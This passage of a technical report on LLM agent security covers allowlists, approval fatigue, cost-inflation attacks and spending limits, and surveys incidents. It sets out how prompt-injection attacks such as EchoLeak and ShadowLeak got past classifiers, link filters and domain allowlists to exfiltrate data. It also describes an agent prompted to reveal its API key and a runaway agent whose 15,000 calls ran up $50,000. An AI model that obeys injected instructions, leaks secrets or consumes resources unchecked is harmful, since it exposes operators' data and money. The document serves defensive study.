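A permitted tool can also become malicious after the operator approves it, as in the endless help page attack. Reviewing the tool more carefully beforehand doesn't fully solve this. Li and colleagues describe an email add-on whose code always does the same thing, but whose written description contains the model's instructions for composing the message. The description contains a fixed template in a harmless version and an instruction to copy in a password in a malicious one. A reviewer who sees only the code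 cannot tell the two versions apart, so the host still has to check each call.

Lists of permitted commands in coding agents have all of these weaknesses. A command that runs a project's tests is harmless in one project, but it executes whatever code the project contains, including code the agent has just downloaded or written. The same command can also take many forms, so rules that compare text are easy to get wrong. It is safer to use such a list to reduce interruptions and rely on an isolated environment to limit the damage.

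### Usefulness, upkeep and approval

The strongest objection to strict allowlists is that they stop agents from doing useful work. Wang and colleagues found that an agent using Progent completed fewer than 30% of AgentPI's tasks without an attack. They also judged that 34 of the 41 defences they reviewed could not support tasks in which the agent has to act on what it reads. The August and October systems appear to do better by separating two uses of outside information. A search result may supply the number of the file the user asked for but may not add a new recipient. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* reports that SARA's task completion rate under attack fell by about ten percentage points when it could no longer use information from earlier authorised calls, with no meaningful gain in security.

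Strict lists are harder to use with a personal agent, because each request needs a new policy, which a model has to write.

Somebody also has to maintain the rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* describes writing policies by hand as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for finding mistakes. If a rule is missing, Progent blocks a legitimate call, and staff will soon notice. In FIDES, according to Narisetty and colleagues, data with a missing label counts as trusted, and nobody may notice until an attacker uses it. Refusing by default makes most mistakes visible. The shop can also keep the policy in the same repository as its code and test it after every change with calls it should allow and calls it should block.

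Hand-written rules can repay the work. When Shi and colleagues wrote rules themselves for the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 3.9% to zero.

The third objection is that people approve everything. Most requests from a coding agent are probably fine, so the 97% approval rate in Claude Code doesn't by itself prove carelessness, but Anthropic's paid testers also approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. Costa and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and give it as a reason to prefer fixed rules. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem how far users are willing and able to intervene.

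Progent's results look much better with human review, when no attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would always reject a malicious address. The result shows what a careful person could achieve with the system, and few of Anthropic's testers were that careful.

One response is to ask for approval less often. In Progent, only 6% of policy updates needed approval, because the rest granted no new permissions. Under the shop's rules, an employee reviews only larger or repeated refunds. If one email in 100 involves such a refund, the shop's 2,000 emails a day produce 20 requests, few enough for an employee to read each one.

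AGATE limits each approval to one tool with exactly the arguments the person saw. By default, an approval expires after 30 minutes or three uses, though a shop would want to allow only one use for a refund. If the model changes the recipient or the amount, it needs a new approval. Only the host can record approvals, so an email or stored note saying that the customer's refunds are already approved does not count as approval. Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE with such a note, and the host refused the call when the operator had not put the refund tool on the allowlist. If the operator has already permitted the tool for general use, the call needs no approval, so the host would run it even if the forged note had prompted the model to make it. AGATE can also run without anyone present. The host then refuses unapproved calls and saves them for later review.

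The shop's employee who approves refunds should also see the order, the amount and the delivery record from the shop's own database, rather than rely on the model's summary, because a hijacked model could write a very persuasive one. The shop can check how well this works by occasionally inserting clearly wrong refund requests, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, and counting how many its staff refuse.

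## Experiments on cost attacks and spending limits

The endless help page attack uses only permitted calls, so the host has to limit the assistant's spending to contain it. Choosing the limit is difficult because long sessions cost much more than short ones even without an attack.

### How the bill grows

Because the host sends the earlier text again at each call, the bill grows faster than the number of calls. Suppose the first prompt has *P* tokens and each tool result adds *T* tokens. The first call takes in *P* tokens, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and call number *n* takes in *P* + (*n* − 1)*T*. Adding up all *N* calls gives a total input of

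*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

The formula leaves out the model's own replies, which also stay in the conversation.

If the first prompt has 1,000 tokens and a hostile tool returns 5,000 tokens each time, 20 calls use 20,000 + 190 × 5,000 = 970,000 input tokens. With a benign tool that returns 500 tokens, the total is 115,000. At an assumed price of $3 per million input tokens, the two sessions cost $2.91 and 35 cents. Doubling the number of calls to 40 raises the attack's total to 3.94 million tokens, about four times as much. Discounts for repeated input lower the price per token, but the total still grows the same way.

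In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues observed this growth in a small test with GPT-5.5, in which a tool added 400 tokens of padding to the pages of a document. When only the first page had padding, every later call contained about 400 extra tokens. When every page had padding, the excess rose from 404 tokens to 812 and then 1,214. When the host removed the padding before the next call, the excess disappeared and the model still completed the task.

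A host can't always delete old tool results to save money, because the model may need them. On tasks that depended on earlier results, agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases when the host deleted those results, and in 10 or 11 of 12, depending on the provider, when fixed code replaced them with short summaries. On another set of tasks, keeping the full text cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarising it. Those tool results had a known format, and help articles would probably be harder to summarise with fixed code.

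### Three studies of cost attacks

The main experiment by Zhang and colleagues, published in September 2026, covered 243 sessions with six families of models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The researchers controlled what a tool returned and tried six attacks. The simplest worked like the endless help page. Others varied the format of the padding, sent the agent from one tool to another, or began with small results and enlarged them later. One asked for long analyses, which use the more expensive output tokens. In the last, the tool kept reporting a confidence level just below the required one and offering another page.

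The researchers could calculate a price for 69 attack sessions, a few of them on additional models. Of these, 51 cost more than $0.10, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The nine honest sessions with a calculated price each cost $0.025 or less. The comparison is inexact because the honest sessions had a different task and the prices leave out discounts for repeated input. When the researchers matched the tasks, limited the sessions to four steps and included the discounts, the attacks cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as honest sessions. Cost attacks therefore seem to add most of their extra cost in long sessions.

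Some models also stopped early. On Llama 3.3, all nine sessions with the simplest attack ended within two turns. The attack that began with small results kept the same model running for longer and used far more tokens.

*Beyond Max Tokens* studies a different attack, which makes the model write more. The attacker runs a tool and changes only its text, adding instructions for the agent to call the tool in numbered steps and write out a long list of numbers each time. The tool returns the real result only after the last step. A search program refined the wording. The researchers tried the attack on six open-weight models in a simulated agent, using a total of 464 queries. In the most extreme case, Mistral Large wrote an average of 57,255 tokens per query, compared with 87 with the unmodified tool. Other work on the same machines slowed to about half its normal speed, so the attack would also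 harm a company that runs its own models and isn't billed for tokens.

The attacker in the third study writes a skill, a package of instructions that a coding agent loads for a particular type of task. People often share skills publicly. *SkillBloat* (Zheng and Chen, 2026) used a model to rewrite 50 real skills so that agents would do unnecessary checks, retries and reports. For each skill, it tried 15 kinds of rewrite and then refined the most expensive one five times. One rewritten skill raised the cost of sorting the entries in a meditation log with GPT-5.5 from $0.21 to $5.41. The agent ran 28 commands instead of three and still completed the task.

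Each study reports a large multiple, but they measure different things:

| Study | Largest multiple | Tokens counted | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 14,293 | All input in a session | Input in the first call of the same session |
| *Beyond Max Tokens* | 658 | Average output per query | Average output with an honest tool |
| Zheng and Chen | 75.86 | Input and output in the most expensive run found for a task | Average of three runs with the original skill |

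The 14,293 figure is a session's total input tokens divided by the input tokens of its first call. By this measure, the 20-call attack above has a multiple of 970 (970,000 tokens divided by 1,000). The honest session has a multiple of 115, and the attack uses only 8.4 times as many tokens as that session. In the study, one honest session reached a multiple of 209.

The other two multiples also depend heavily on the baseline. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the model Seed generated 85,037 tokens per query under attack, far more than Mistral Large, but its multiple was only 65.5 because it normally generated 1,298. The 75.86 is the worst result for a single task. Averages for the four combinations of agent and model that Zheng and Chen tested ranged from 5.4 to 10.1. For GPT-5.5 the average was 6.0, but the bill for the whole set of tasks grew by a factor of only 3.5, from $133 to $464, probably because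 the largest multiples came from cheap tasks. The cost per session in dollars would be more useful to an operator planning a budget.

### Four limits on a session

Zhang and colleagues propose that, before each model call, the host check the prompt's size and growth, the number of calls and the money spent. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The table applies each moderate limit on its own to the two 20-call sessions, with input priced at $3 per million tokens and output not counted.

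| Limit | Moderate setting | Attack (5,000 tokens per result) | Honest session (500 tokens per result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 20,000 input tokens in a call, or 50,000 in the session | Stops before call 5 | Stops before call 13 |
| Growth | The prompt grows by more than 10,000 tokens between calls, or by more than both 2,000 tokens and three times the first prompt | Stops before call 2 | Does not stop |
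| Calls | Five turns in a row with tool calls, three tool calls per turn, 15 in total | Stops at call 6 | Stops at call 6 |
| Money | $0.10 | Stops before call 5 | Stops before call 12 |

The first hostile result would increase the prompt from 1,000 tokens to 6,000. That increase is five times the size of the first prompt, so the growth limit stops the attack after one call. Without the growth limit, the first four calls would take in 1,000, 6,000, 11,000 and 16,000 tokens. These 34,000 tokens would cost 10.2 cents, which is over the money limit. The money limit takes effect only after a call has crossed it, so the shop would still pay the extra 0.2 cents. A fifth call would have 21,000 tokens, which is over the size limit.

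The honest session never triggers the growth limit, but each of the other three limits would stop it early, and it reaches the call limit first. The relaxed settings allow ten turns in a row and $0.50, which lets both the honest session and the attack run longer. The attack's growth now stays within the limit, and it makes nine calls and costs $0.57 before the size and money limits stop it.

An attacker who knows the moderate settings can stay just within the growth limit. With 3,000 tokens per result, the prompt grows by exactly three times its original size, which is allowed. The attack makes five calls and costs 10.5 cents before the other limits stop it. This is only slightly more than the cost of an attack by someone who doesn't know the settings when the growth limit is off, so the four limits together contain the damage quite well.

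When Zhang and colleagues applied the limits to records of 41 attacks, every setting stopped all of them. The growth limit acted first in most cases and raised false alarms in only 2 of 1,050 benign runs. A simpler rule, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens, stopped the six types of attack with no false alarms, but let through about 26% of the attacks' cost, compared with 5% for a version of the growth limit. Recorded attacks can't adapt, however. In 25 live attack sessions, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and a provider's own size limit had already stopped the other two.

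Fixed limits are useful partly because these attacks are hard to recognise. *Beyond Max Tokens* tested two safety models that read the whole session, and also asked the attacked model to check its own behaviour. Each approach flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because the extra steps looked like part of the task. Limits on tokens and calls capped the cost but did not stop the attack from working, and it tended to use up whatever the limit allowed.

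The limits belong in the host application because only the host has access to both the task and the budget. Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to the maintainers of a Python toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents. The maintainers replied that limiting what goes back to the model is the host's job. Few public tool servers have such limits in their code, as the next section describes.

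### What the limits do to honest work

Zhang and colleagues also ran 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and the moderate call limit interrupted every one at the sixth turn. They then changed the rule to restrict long sessions only if the prompt is also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, but the researchers had used the same workflows to design it. The $0.10 spending limit still stopped seven of them.

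In another experiment, agents attempted 24 tasks under two budgets. One was fixed at $0.10, and the other started at $0.10 but rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the agent reached milestones. The host checked each milestone itself because a hostile tool could falsely report progress. Agents completed 13 of the 24 with the fixed budget and 22 with the rising one.

The rising budget also allowed up to 60% more spending, so the result doesn't show that tying the budget to progress helps. A fixed budget of $0.16 might have done just as well. The typical session under the rising budget cost about $0.11, so the fixed limit was slightly below what a session normally costs. All nine sessions that the fixed limit interrupted had already passed nine of their ten milestones.

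The order of the runs also affected the comparison. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-budget run came first. When it came second, the provider had already stored much more of the text and charged less for it, so the same $0.10 paid for more work. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

Zheng and Chen tested a limit on sessions under attack, stopping each agent once it had written twice as many tokens as it needed with the original skill. Average total token use fell to between 1.24 and 1.39 times the normal amount, but agents completed only 48 to 68% of tasks, compared with 80 to 92% under attack without a limit. Many agents presumably used up their allowance on the unnecessary steps before finishing the real work.

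These results suggest setting limits from the measured cost of real jobs. The shop's kettle case costs about four cents, so a limit of 20 cents per email leaves room for a case five times as expensive. An assistant that also handled long warranty disputes would need a separate limit for them. When an email reaches its limit, the host can pass it and the work done so far to an employee, so the customer still gets an answer.

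### Reserving money before a call

A limit also has to hold when many calls run at once. Suppose the shop has a $10 limit and has spent $9.90 when 50 model calls begin at the same moment, each costing $0.40. If the host only checks whether recorded spending is below $10, all 50 calls pass, because it has not yet recorded any of their costs. The total rises to 9.90 + 50 × 0.40 = $29.90.

The host can prevent this by reserving money before each call and settling the account afterwards:

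1. It calculates the most the call could cost. A prompt of 100,000 tokens costs $0.20 at $2 per million. If the host caps the reply at 20,000 tokens, the output can cost at most another $0.20 at $10 per million.
2. It adds this $0.40 to the money already spent or reserved. If the sum is within the limit, it records the reservation. Otherwise it refuses the call.
3. It makes the call.
4. It replaces the reservation with the actual cost. If the model wrote only 2,000 tokens, the call cost $0.22, and the other $0.18 becomes available again.

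With $9.90 spent, the host now refuses all 50 calls. With $9.00 spent, it would allow two and refuse the other 48. The check and the reservation in step 2 must be a single database operation, or two processes could both reserve the last $0.40. If a call fails without reporting its usage, the host should keep the reservation until the provider's charge is confirmed.

Reservations make the host refuse some calls that the budget could have covered, because most replies are shorter than the maximum. A lower maximum reduces this problem but may cut off long answers. Tools that run on the provider's servers, such as web search, can also add charges during a call, so the host's estimate needs to include them.

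Anthropic offers companies using Claude Code a gateway with a simpler method. The gateway looks up a developer's recorded spending before each request and adds the cost after the response. Because it doesn't reserve any of the budget for requests in progress, a burst of simultaneous requests could exceed the limit. Developers can't avoid charges by cancelling a request early, because the gateway estimates the cost of the text it has already sent.

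When its spending database is unavailable, the gateway by default lets requests through after two seconds, so that a database failure doesn't stop everyone's work. Companies can choose to block requests instead, which guarantees that nobody spends money without a record. The shop might prefer this, since its employees can answer emails themselves during a short failure.

### Provider limits and late data

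The host's own limit can have bugs, and someone who steals the shop's API key can bypass the host altogether. A limit at the provider is therefore a useful backstop, provided that it really stops spending. Some controls called budgets only send a warning:

- OpenAI offers both alerts and an optional hard monthly limit for an organisation or a project. OpenAI's *Spend limits* says that requests fail at the hard limit, but that enforcement is not instantaneous and spending can go slightly over.
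- Anthropic sets monthly caps, starting at $500 for its Start tier, and lets customers set lower limits for the whole organisation or a workspace within it. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, requests then fail until the next month or until somebody raises the limit.
- Google lets developers cap monthly spending on a Gemini project. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* gives a delay of about ten minutes, during which the customer pays for any excess.
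- Google Cloud has budgets that only send alerts and others that pause one service in one project. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that the caps rely on quick estimates, because actual cost data can take more than 24 hours to appear. Requests already running continue, and the customer pays for them.
- AWS sends budget alerts based on data that AWS updates up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. Costs can pass the threshold before any alert arrives.
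- Microsoft has no hard spending limit for its Azure OpenAI service. Budgets only send alerts unless the customer builds something that acts on them, and the cost data can arrive late.

These delays matter most when an application spends money quickly. If a runaway application costs $100 an hour, a 10-minute delay costs about $17 and a 12-hour delay costs $1,200.

AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* describes how customers can use a budget alert to stop spending on Bedrock, the AWS service for running language models. When spending reaches the budget, the alert starts a small program that adds a rule denying the team access to the models. The program depends on billing data that arrives late, so the article recommends a slightly lower limit if the company needs a firm ceiling.

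Hard limits have exceptions too. If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap after it has stopped a service, the cap won't take effect again that month unless they also raise its amount. Anthropic warns that a limit on an organisation's default workspace may not cover some usage, including sessions of Anthropic-hosted agents, though the limit for the whole organisation does cover those sessions.

Providers also change how their limits work. When OpenAI introduced monthly project limits that rejected further requests, Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, was pleased that he could finally publish a demo without risking "accidental bankruptcy". In *Project limits not being respected*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user later wrote that support staff had confirmed the limits now only sent notifications and that the documentation was wrong. OpenAI now offers hard limits again. An operator can check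 what a limit does by setting it to $1 on a test project and exceeding it, as AWS re:Post recommends for its own method.

### When one attacker uses up the budget

A hard limit prevents a large bill, but it lets an attacker cause an outage by using up the budget. The shop has a daily budget of $150 and a limit of 20 cents per email, so an attacker who sends 750 long, complicated complaints overnight can leave everyone else without a reply from the assistant until the next day.

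Limits for each user contain this damage. If each sender can use at most $1 a day, one attacker can use less than 1% of the budget. The shop still needs the overall limit, because 2,000 customers with $1 each could spend $2,000. Anthropic's gateway also applies a group's limit to each developer separately. Anthropic warns that one runaway group of agents could otherwise spend the organisation's whole budget. Runaway spending also happens without an attacker, as some of the incidents in the next section show.

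An attacker with 150 email addresses could still use up the shop's $150 budget at $1 per address. The shop could therefore reserve $100 for senders whose address matches an existing order and let everyone else share the remaining $50. The attacker could then stop the assistant from answering senders without orders, but most customers with orders would still get a reply.

Per-user limits do not protect against the hostile help centre, because its padded pages make many honest customers' emails expensive without any single customer spending an unusual amount. The host also needs a limit on the tool. It can shorten every `search_help` result to 500 tokens, which by the formula reduces the input of a 20-call session from 970,000 tokens to 115,000. If the tool's results suddenly cost several times the usual amount, the host can switch off the tool and let employees answer questions about shop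 policy.

The length of the budget period determines how long an outage can last. The hard limits at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are usually monthly. If an attacker exhausts one on the third of the month, the assistant may be unavailable for four weeks unless somebody raises the limit. A daily limit in the host shortens this to a day at most. Staff should find out what used up the budget before raising any limit, because otherwise they may give the attacker more to spend.

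### What a budget does against injection

A budget cannot stop a single harmful call, such as a $50 refund, but it can limit bulk data theft, and the call limit does this better than the spending limit. Suppose the shop used the moderate settings of Zhang and colleagues but had no rule about whose orders the assistant may read. A hidden instruction could make the model look up three orders in each of four turns and then send all 12 records in one email. Without the limit on calls per turn, the model could request far more orders in its first reply. The host should therefore count tool calls as well as model calls.

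An attacker can also send many emails. If each email can leak 12 records, 100 emails can leak 1,200 without any session exceeding its limit. A daily limit for each sender reduces this number. Sensitive tools can also have their own limits across all senders. If the assistant normally reads about 1,000 orders a day, the host could stop `read_order` at 1,500 and alert staff. Without the alert, staff would have no reason to investigate, because the theft costs only a few dollars in tokens.

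## Incidents, code audits and surveys of deployed applications

Incident reports, issue trackers and published code reveal faults in deployed applications, including ones that researchers did not think to test for. These sources cannot show how often such faults occur, because many operators never notice a leak and those who do have little reason to publish it. Academic reviews also miss some of the published evidence. For example, Chu reviewed 116 papers on agent security, but the search method left out most vendor advisories, red-team reports and talks at hacker conferences.

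### EchoLeak: one email past three safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data from it by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from the discoverers' account:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email that reads like a business request to compile confidential project files. It adds that, for compliance, the answer should not mention the email.
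2. Later, the employee asks Copilot about a project. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents, and the model follows its instructions.
3. The model's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential text.
4. The employee's Outlook or Teams loads the image automatically, which sends the address to the attacker's server.

The employee doesn't click anything and sees at most a broken image. Copilot had no tool for sending email, so the attacker got the data out through Copilot's reply. In *Silent Egress*, the reply usually looked harmless while a separate web request carried the key, so operators have to check both replies and outgoing web requests.

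Microsoft had three safeguards in the way.

| Safeguard | What it could stop | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier that looked for injections in incoming text | Obvious commands to ignore earlier instructions | The email was worded as a request to a person |
| Filter that removed external links from replies | Links with the address written directly after the link text | The reply listed the address separately, in a reference at the end |
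| Allowlist of domains that replies could load images from | Requests to the attacker's own domain | A Microsoft Teams address on the list would fetch any other address passed to it |

Two of the four runtime controls were therefore present in some form, and both failed. The link filter served as a DLP filter, but it checked for one way of writing a link and not for confidential text. The domain allowlist permitted a site that forwards requests elsewhere, a weakness that Lan and colleagues later described. The classifier, like the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested, let through attacks that looked like office instructions.

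A cost budget would not have helped, since the attack needs only one ordinary question. A stricter allowlist that excluded the forwarding address would have blocked the automatic request. A rule based on where data came from would also have blocked it, provided the rule treated an image address as a message to the server's operator and kept internal text out of it. Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules of this kind. They also suggest marking external text with tags, but tags alone made no difference in Lan and colleagues' experiment.

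Aim Security reported the flaw privately in January. Microsoft had started on a fix by April and completed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. During those months, a switch that turned off external images in Copilot's replies could have blocked the automatic route, although a user could still have clicked a link. The advisory, CVE-2025-32711, came out on June 11.

EchoLeak is evidence that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft scored its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

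Researchers demonstrated an attack similar to EchoLeak on Copilot a year earlier, although Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to get data out of a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier flaw, from February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Unlike EchoLeak, this attack required the user to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. Amazon responded to a related problem in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by stopping the assistant from displaying links.

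ShadowLeak, a flaw reported to OpenAI in June 2025, shows why the lack of known victims is weak reassurance. An email with hidden instructions made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature look for sensitive data in a connected Gmail account, then visit a web address containing that data. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August.

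### A data-protection rule that did not apply

Early in 2026, the same product had a failure that involved no attacker. Companies can put a sensitivity label, such as Confidential, on an email or document and set a DLP policy that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label. This policy filters what enters the prompt rather than what leaves the application.

On January 21, customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising confidential emails despite their labels. In a February 3 advisory, quoted in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), Microsoft blamed "a code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appeared to be unaffected. A fix was being rolled out to customers by February 10. CPO Magazine describes it as a configuration update and warns that emails from before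 February 20 may have been affected.

Microsoft confirmed press reports that Copilot summarised confidential emails despite DLP rules, but some of the alarm went further than the evidence. In a statement quoted in Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot*, Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they were not already authorised to see. The health service in England, which had posted the advisory for its staff, said that no patient information had been exposed and that drafts and sent emails remained visible only to their creators, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

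Microsoft also said that its data protection policies had "remained intact", which overstates the protection, because the policies were still in the settings but Copilot did not apply them to two folders. TechInformed notes that the public copies of the advisory do not give the number of affected organisations or emails, or the date when the defect first appeared. The affected folders may also have held other people's words, because, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out, a sent reply often includes the messages it answers.

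Some customers may have had less protection than they thought even without the bug. According to Microsoft's documentation, quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, content that a label excludes from Copilot in certain Office apps is still available in Teams and Copilot Chat.

Of the four controls, only the DLP filter was meant to prevent this, and it failed. Ordinary access permissions limited the harm, because Copilot could read only what the user could read. A cost budget would not have helped. A company that could switch off Copilot Chat for its own staff could have protected the emails that way while it waited for Microsoft to fix the problem.

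The laboratory studies of DLP filters measure how much private data a filter finds in the text it receives. They would not have detected this fault, because a filter misses everything in a folder it never checks, however accurate it is elsewhere. The Office365ITPros article describes a simple test that would have detected it, which is to send a labelled message about an invented "Project Bunny" and ask Copilot about it. The fix had already arrived when this test was run, and Copilot answered that it had found a reference but could not disclose the content. An operator can put such a message in every folder and repeat the question after each update. Sent Items is an obvious folder to include, according to the article, since confidential messages routinely end up there.

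### A stolen key

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A METR researcher was running agents on a personal rented server, behind an app written largely by AI. The app had a fault that made it fail open, letting people in when it should have kept them out, according to The Stack's *how a vibe coded app let hackers use 600k*. METR thinks the attacker searched recently registered websites for apps of this kind. The attacker then prompted an agent directly to reveal its key, and added a login key to keep access to the server, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*.

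Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits, or nearly $29,000 a day. METR did not lose that money, because the model's developer had supplied the credits for free, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. But free credits also meant that METR received no bill that could have alerted it, and METR says there was "no natural token spend ceiling". Its staff regularly ran very large evaluations and were used to strange API errors, so the signs of heavy use did not stand out.

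A spending limit at the provider could have stopped this, but a budget in the host could not. If the researcher's experiment had used a separate project with a hard limit of $5,000 a month, the loss would have been at most about $10,000, even if the three weeks had spanned two calendar months. A DLP filter could also have blocked the reply that leaked the key, since an operator knows its own keys and can match them exactly. Keeping the key where the agent could not read it, as Willison advises, would have been better still.

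Other thieves work on a larger scale and resell the access, a crime known as LLMjacking. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports bills of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total. Unit 42, the incident team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has seen criminals feed exposed credentials into a resale service within minutes, which led to nearly $1 million in charges before anyone contained the abuse.

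Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with the security firm Mandiant, puts victims' costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. Such figures come from companies that sell help with these incidents. Victims with small losses have less reason to call them, so the typical theft probably costs much less.

### Bills without a thief

Mandiant's *AI Risk and Resilience Report 2026* (2026) describes a financial-services company that used an agent to find and correct anomalies in its accounts. One record contained a corrupted empty value, and the tool the agent used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to repair it, making more than 15,000 calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live transactions before anyone noticed. Pogorelec (2026) reported the case in the trade press in *One runaway AI agent racked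 up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026) retells it in detail in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*.

The average call cost about $3.30. At the Sonnet 5.5 price, that would buy more than 1.6 million input tokens, which is more than the context window holds, so the company probably used a more expensive model or the total includes other cloud services. The agent also made more than four calls a second, which suggests that many ran at once, so it needed a budget that reserves money before each call. A limit of 100 calls per record would have stopped it after about $330. Spending limits don't directly address the disrupted transactions, but an allowlist restricting what the agent could write to the billing databases might have prevented them.

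In a smaller case, a payment setting defeated a spending limit. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026), in *Fortune*, reports that Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, discovered that an agent had wasted $1,000 of tokens in a weekend. The agent paid from a prepaid balance, which would normally work as a hard limit. But Jenkins had set it to charge his card another $1,000 whenever it ran out, according to *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026). The spending stopped because Jenkins noticed it.

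The loop can also be outside the agent. The programmer Steven Yue built an imitation of the website Hacker News in which a model invents each page when somebody opens it. In *I spent $200 a month to SEO-poison Google search results*, Yue (2026) describes finding a bill of about $600 on a credit card statement. The server's logs showed steady traffic from one address, which belonged to Google's search crawler. Each page it loaded contained newly invented links, so it never ran out of pages, and Yue paid for each one. Unlike in the endless help page example, the victim was the owner of the pages, and there was no attacker. In July the pages cost about $20 a day. A daily limit of $2 would have reduced that to about $60 a month, but the site would have stopped working for human visitors each day once the crawler used up the budget.

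### A survey of public bug reports

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) systematically searched the issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building agents and found 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which an application spent more than its operator intended. He also found 47 supporting entries that were not incidents themselves. In most of these, developers admitted that a spending control was missing or broken, or users asked them to add one.

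Retry loops like the accounting agent's were the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries. Another 22 involved costs that operators could not see properly, 13 involved growing prompts, and 12 came from software that had no way to set a budget. These counts are rough because the two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed at only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much better, at 0.84, on what kind of report each entry was.

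Khan says the catalogue proves that such problems recur, but not how often, because he chose the projects partly for having them. As a check, he examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without the catalogue's search terms and found relevant reports in 12. The problem is therefore unlikely to be confined to a few badly written tools, but the share of users who suffer an overrun remains unknown. Only one person classified the reports from these 20 projects.

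The largest loss in the catalogue was about $2,150, far below the accounting agent's $50,000. The catalogue draws on bug reports for free software, which come largely from individual developers and seldom describe large companies' losses. The accounting agent's case comes from journalists, who choose the most expensive cases. Neither figure is a reliable guide to a typical loss.

Eleven entries concern agents that hand work to several others at once. These agents can overspend a shared budget in the same way as the 50 simultaneous calls in the previous section. When Khan reproduced the fault, a program with an unprotected counter exceeded its limit in all 30 runs, but it never did so when the counter was properly locked so that only one process could change it at a time.

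### What the code of tool servers contains

Zhang and colleagues examined published code instead of failures. They collected public repositories of MCP servers, which offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, and of related connection software. They searched the code for four kinds of safeguard: limits on the amount of text, the rate of requests, repeated calls and spending. Two of the researchers checked every match, because an automatic search can wrongly count a variable that merely has "budget" in its name.

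An initial scan of 3,830 repositories, usually covering only one file from each, found a verified safeguard in 71 (1.9%). A full audit of 95 randomly chosen repositories then found at least one in 17 (18%). Nine limited repeated calls, seven limited the rate of requests, five limited the amount of text and one limited cost. None had all four kinds. The initial scan had missed 16 of the 17, so 1.9% is a severe undercount and 18% is the better estimate. With a sample of 95, the true share could be anywhere from about 12% to 27%.

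The audit covers only source code, so its count misses limits that an operator may set in a running server's configuration or enforce through a gateway in front of the server. It also doesn't cover the host, where the maintainers of the MCP toolkit for Python said such limits belong.

The low numbers are therefore not evidence that most agents run without a budget. But given these numbers, the shop should not expect the company behind `search_help` to cap the length of its results or the number of pages, so it must cap both in its own host.

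### Where the field differs from the laboratory

None of the expensive incidents above began with a padded tool result, the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested in most detail. They do not estimate how common the attack is or explain why anyone would attempt it. The incident reports include stolen keys but no padded pages, perhaps because a thief can resell model access, while someone who pads a help page gains nothing except the victim's loss. Padded pages may also go unreported because they are harder to recognise, and a victim might attribute the bill to heavy use.

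An operator should therefore set a hard limit at the provider before adding session limits like those of Zhang and colleagues. Session limits are still worth having because they stop accidental retry loops, the most common fault in Khan's catalogue, as well as attacks from hostile pages.

In the published cases of data theft, researchers got data out of Copilot and ChatGPT with techniques that also work in laboratory experiments, but neither case has a known victim. The Copilot labelling fault did affect customers, but it needed no prompt injection. If it had coincided with a flaw like EchoLeak, an outsider could have asked for the emails that the labels were supposed to keep from the model.

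## How a kill switch works without a deployment

If the support assistant starts sending customers' orders to strangers, a kill switch lets the shop stop it before the developers fix the code and release a new version. A release takes time, and much of the delay is deliberate.

### Why releases are slow

A release usually has five steps:

1. A developer writes the fix.
2. A colleague reviews it.
3. A build system turns the code into a package that the machines can run.
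4. Automated tests check the package.
5. The new version goes to a few machines and then, in stages, to the rest.

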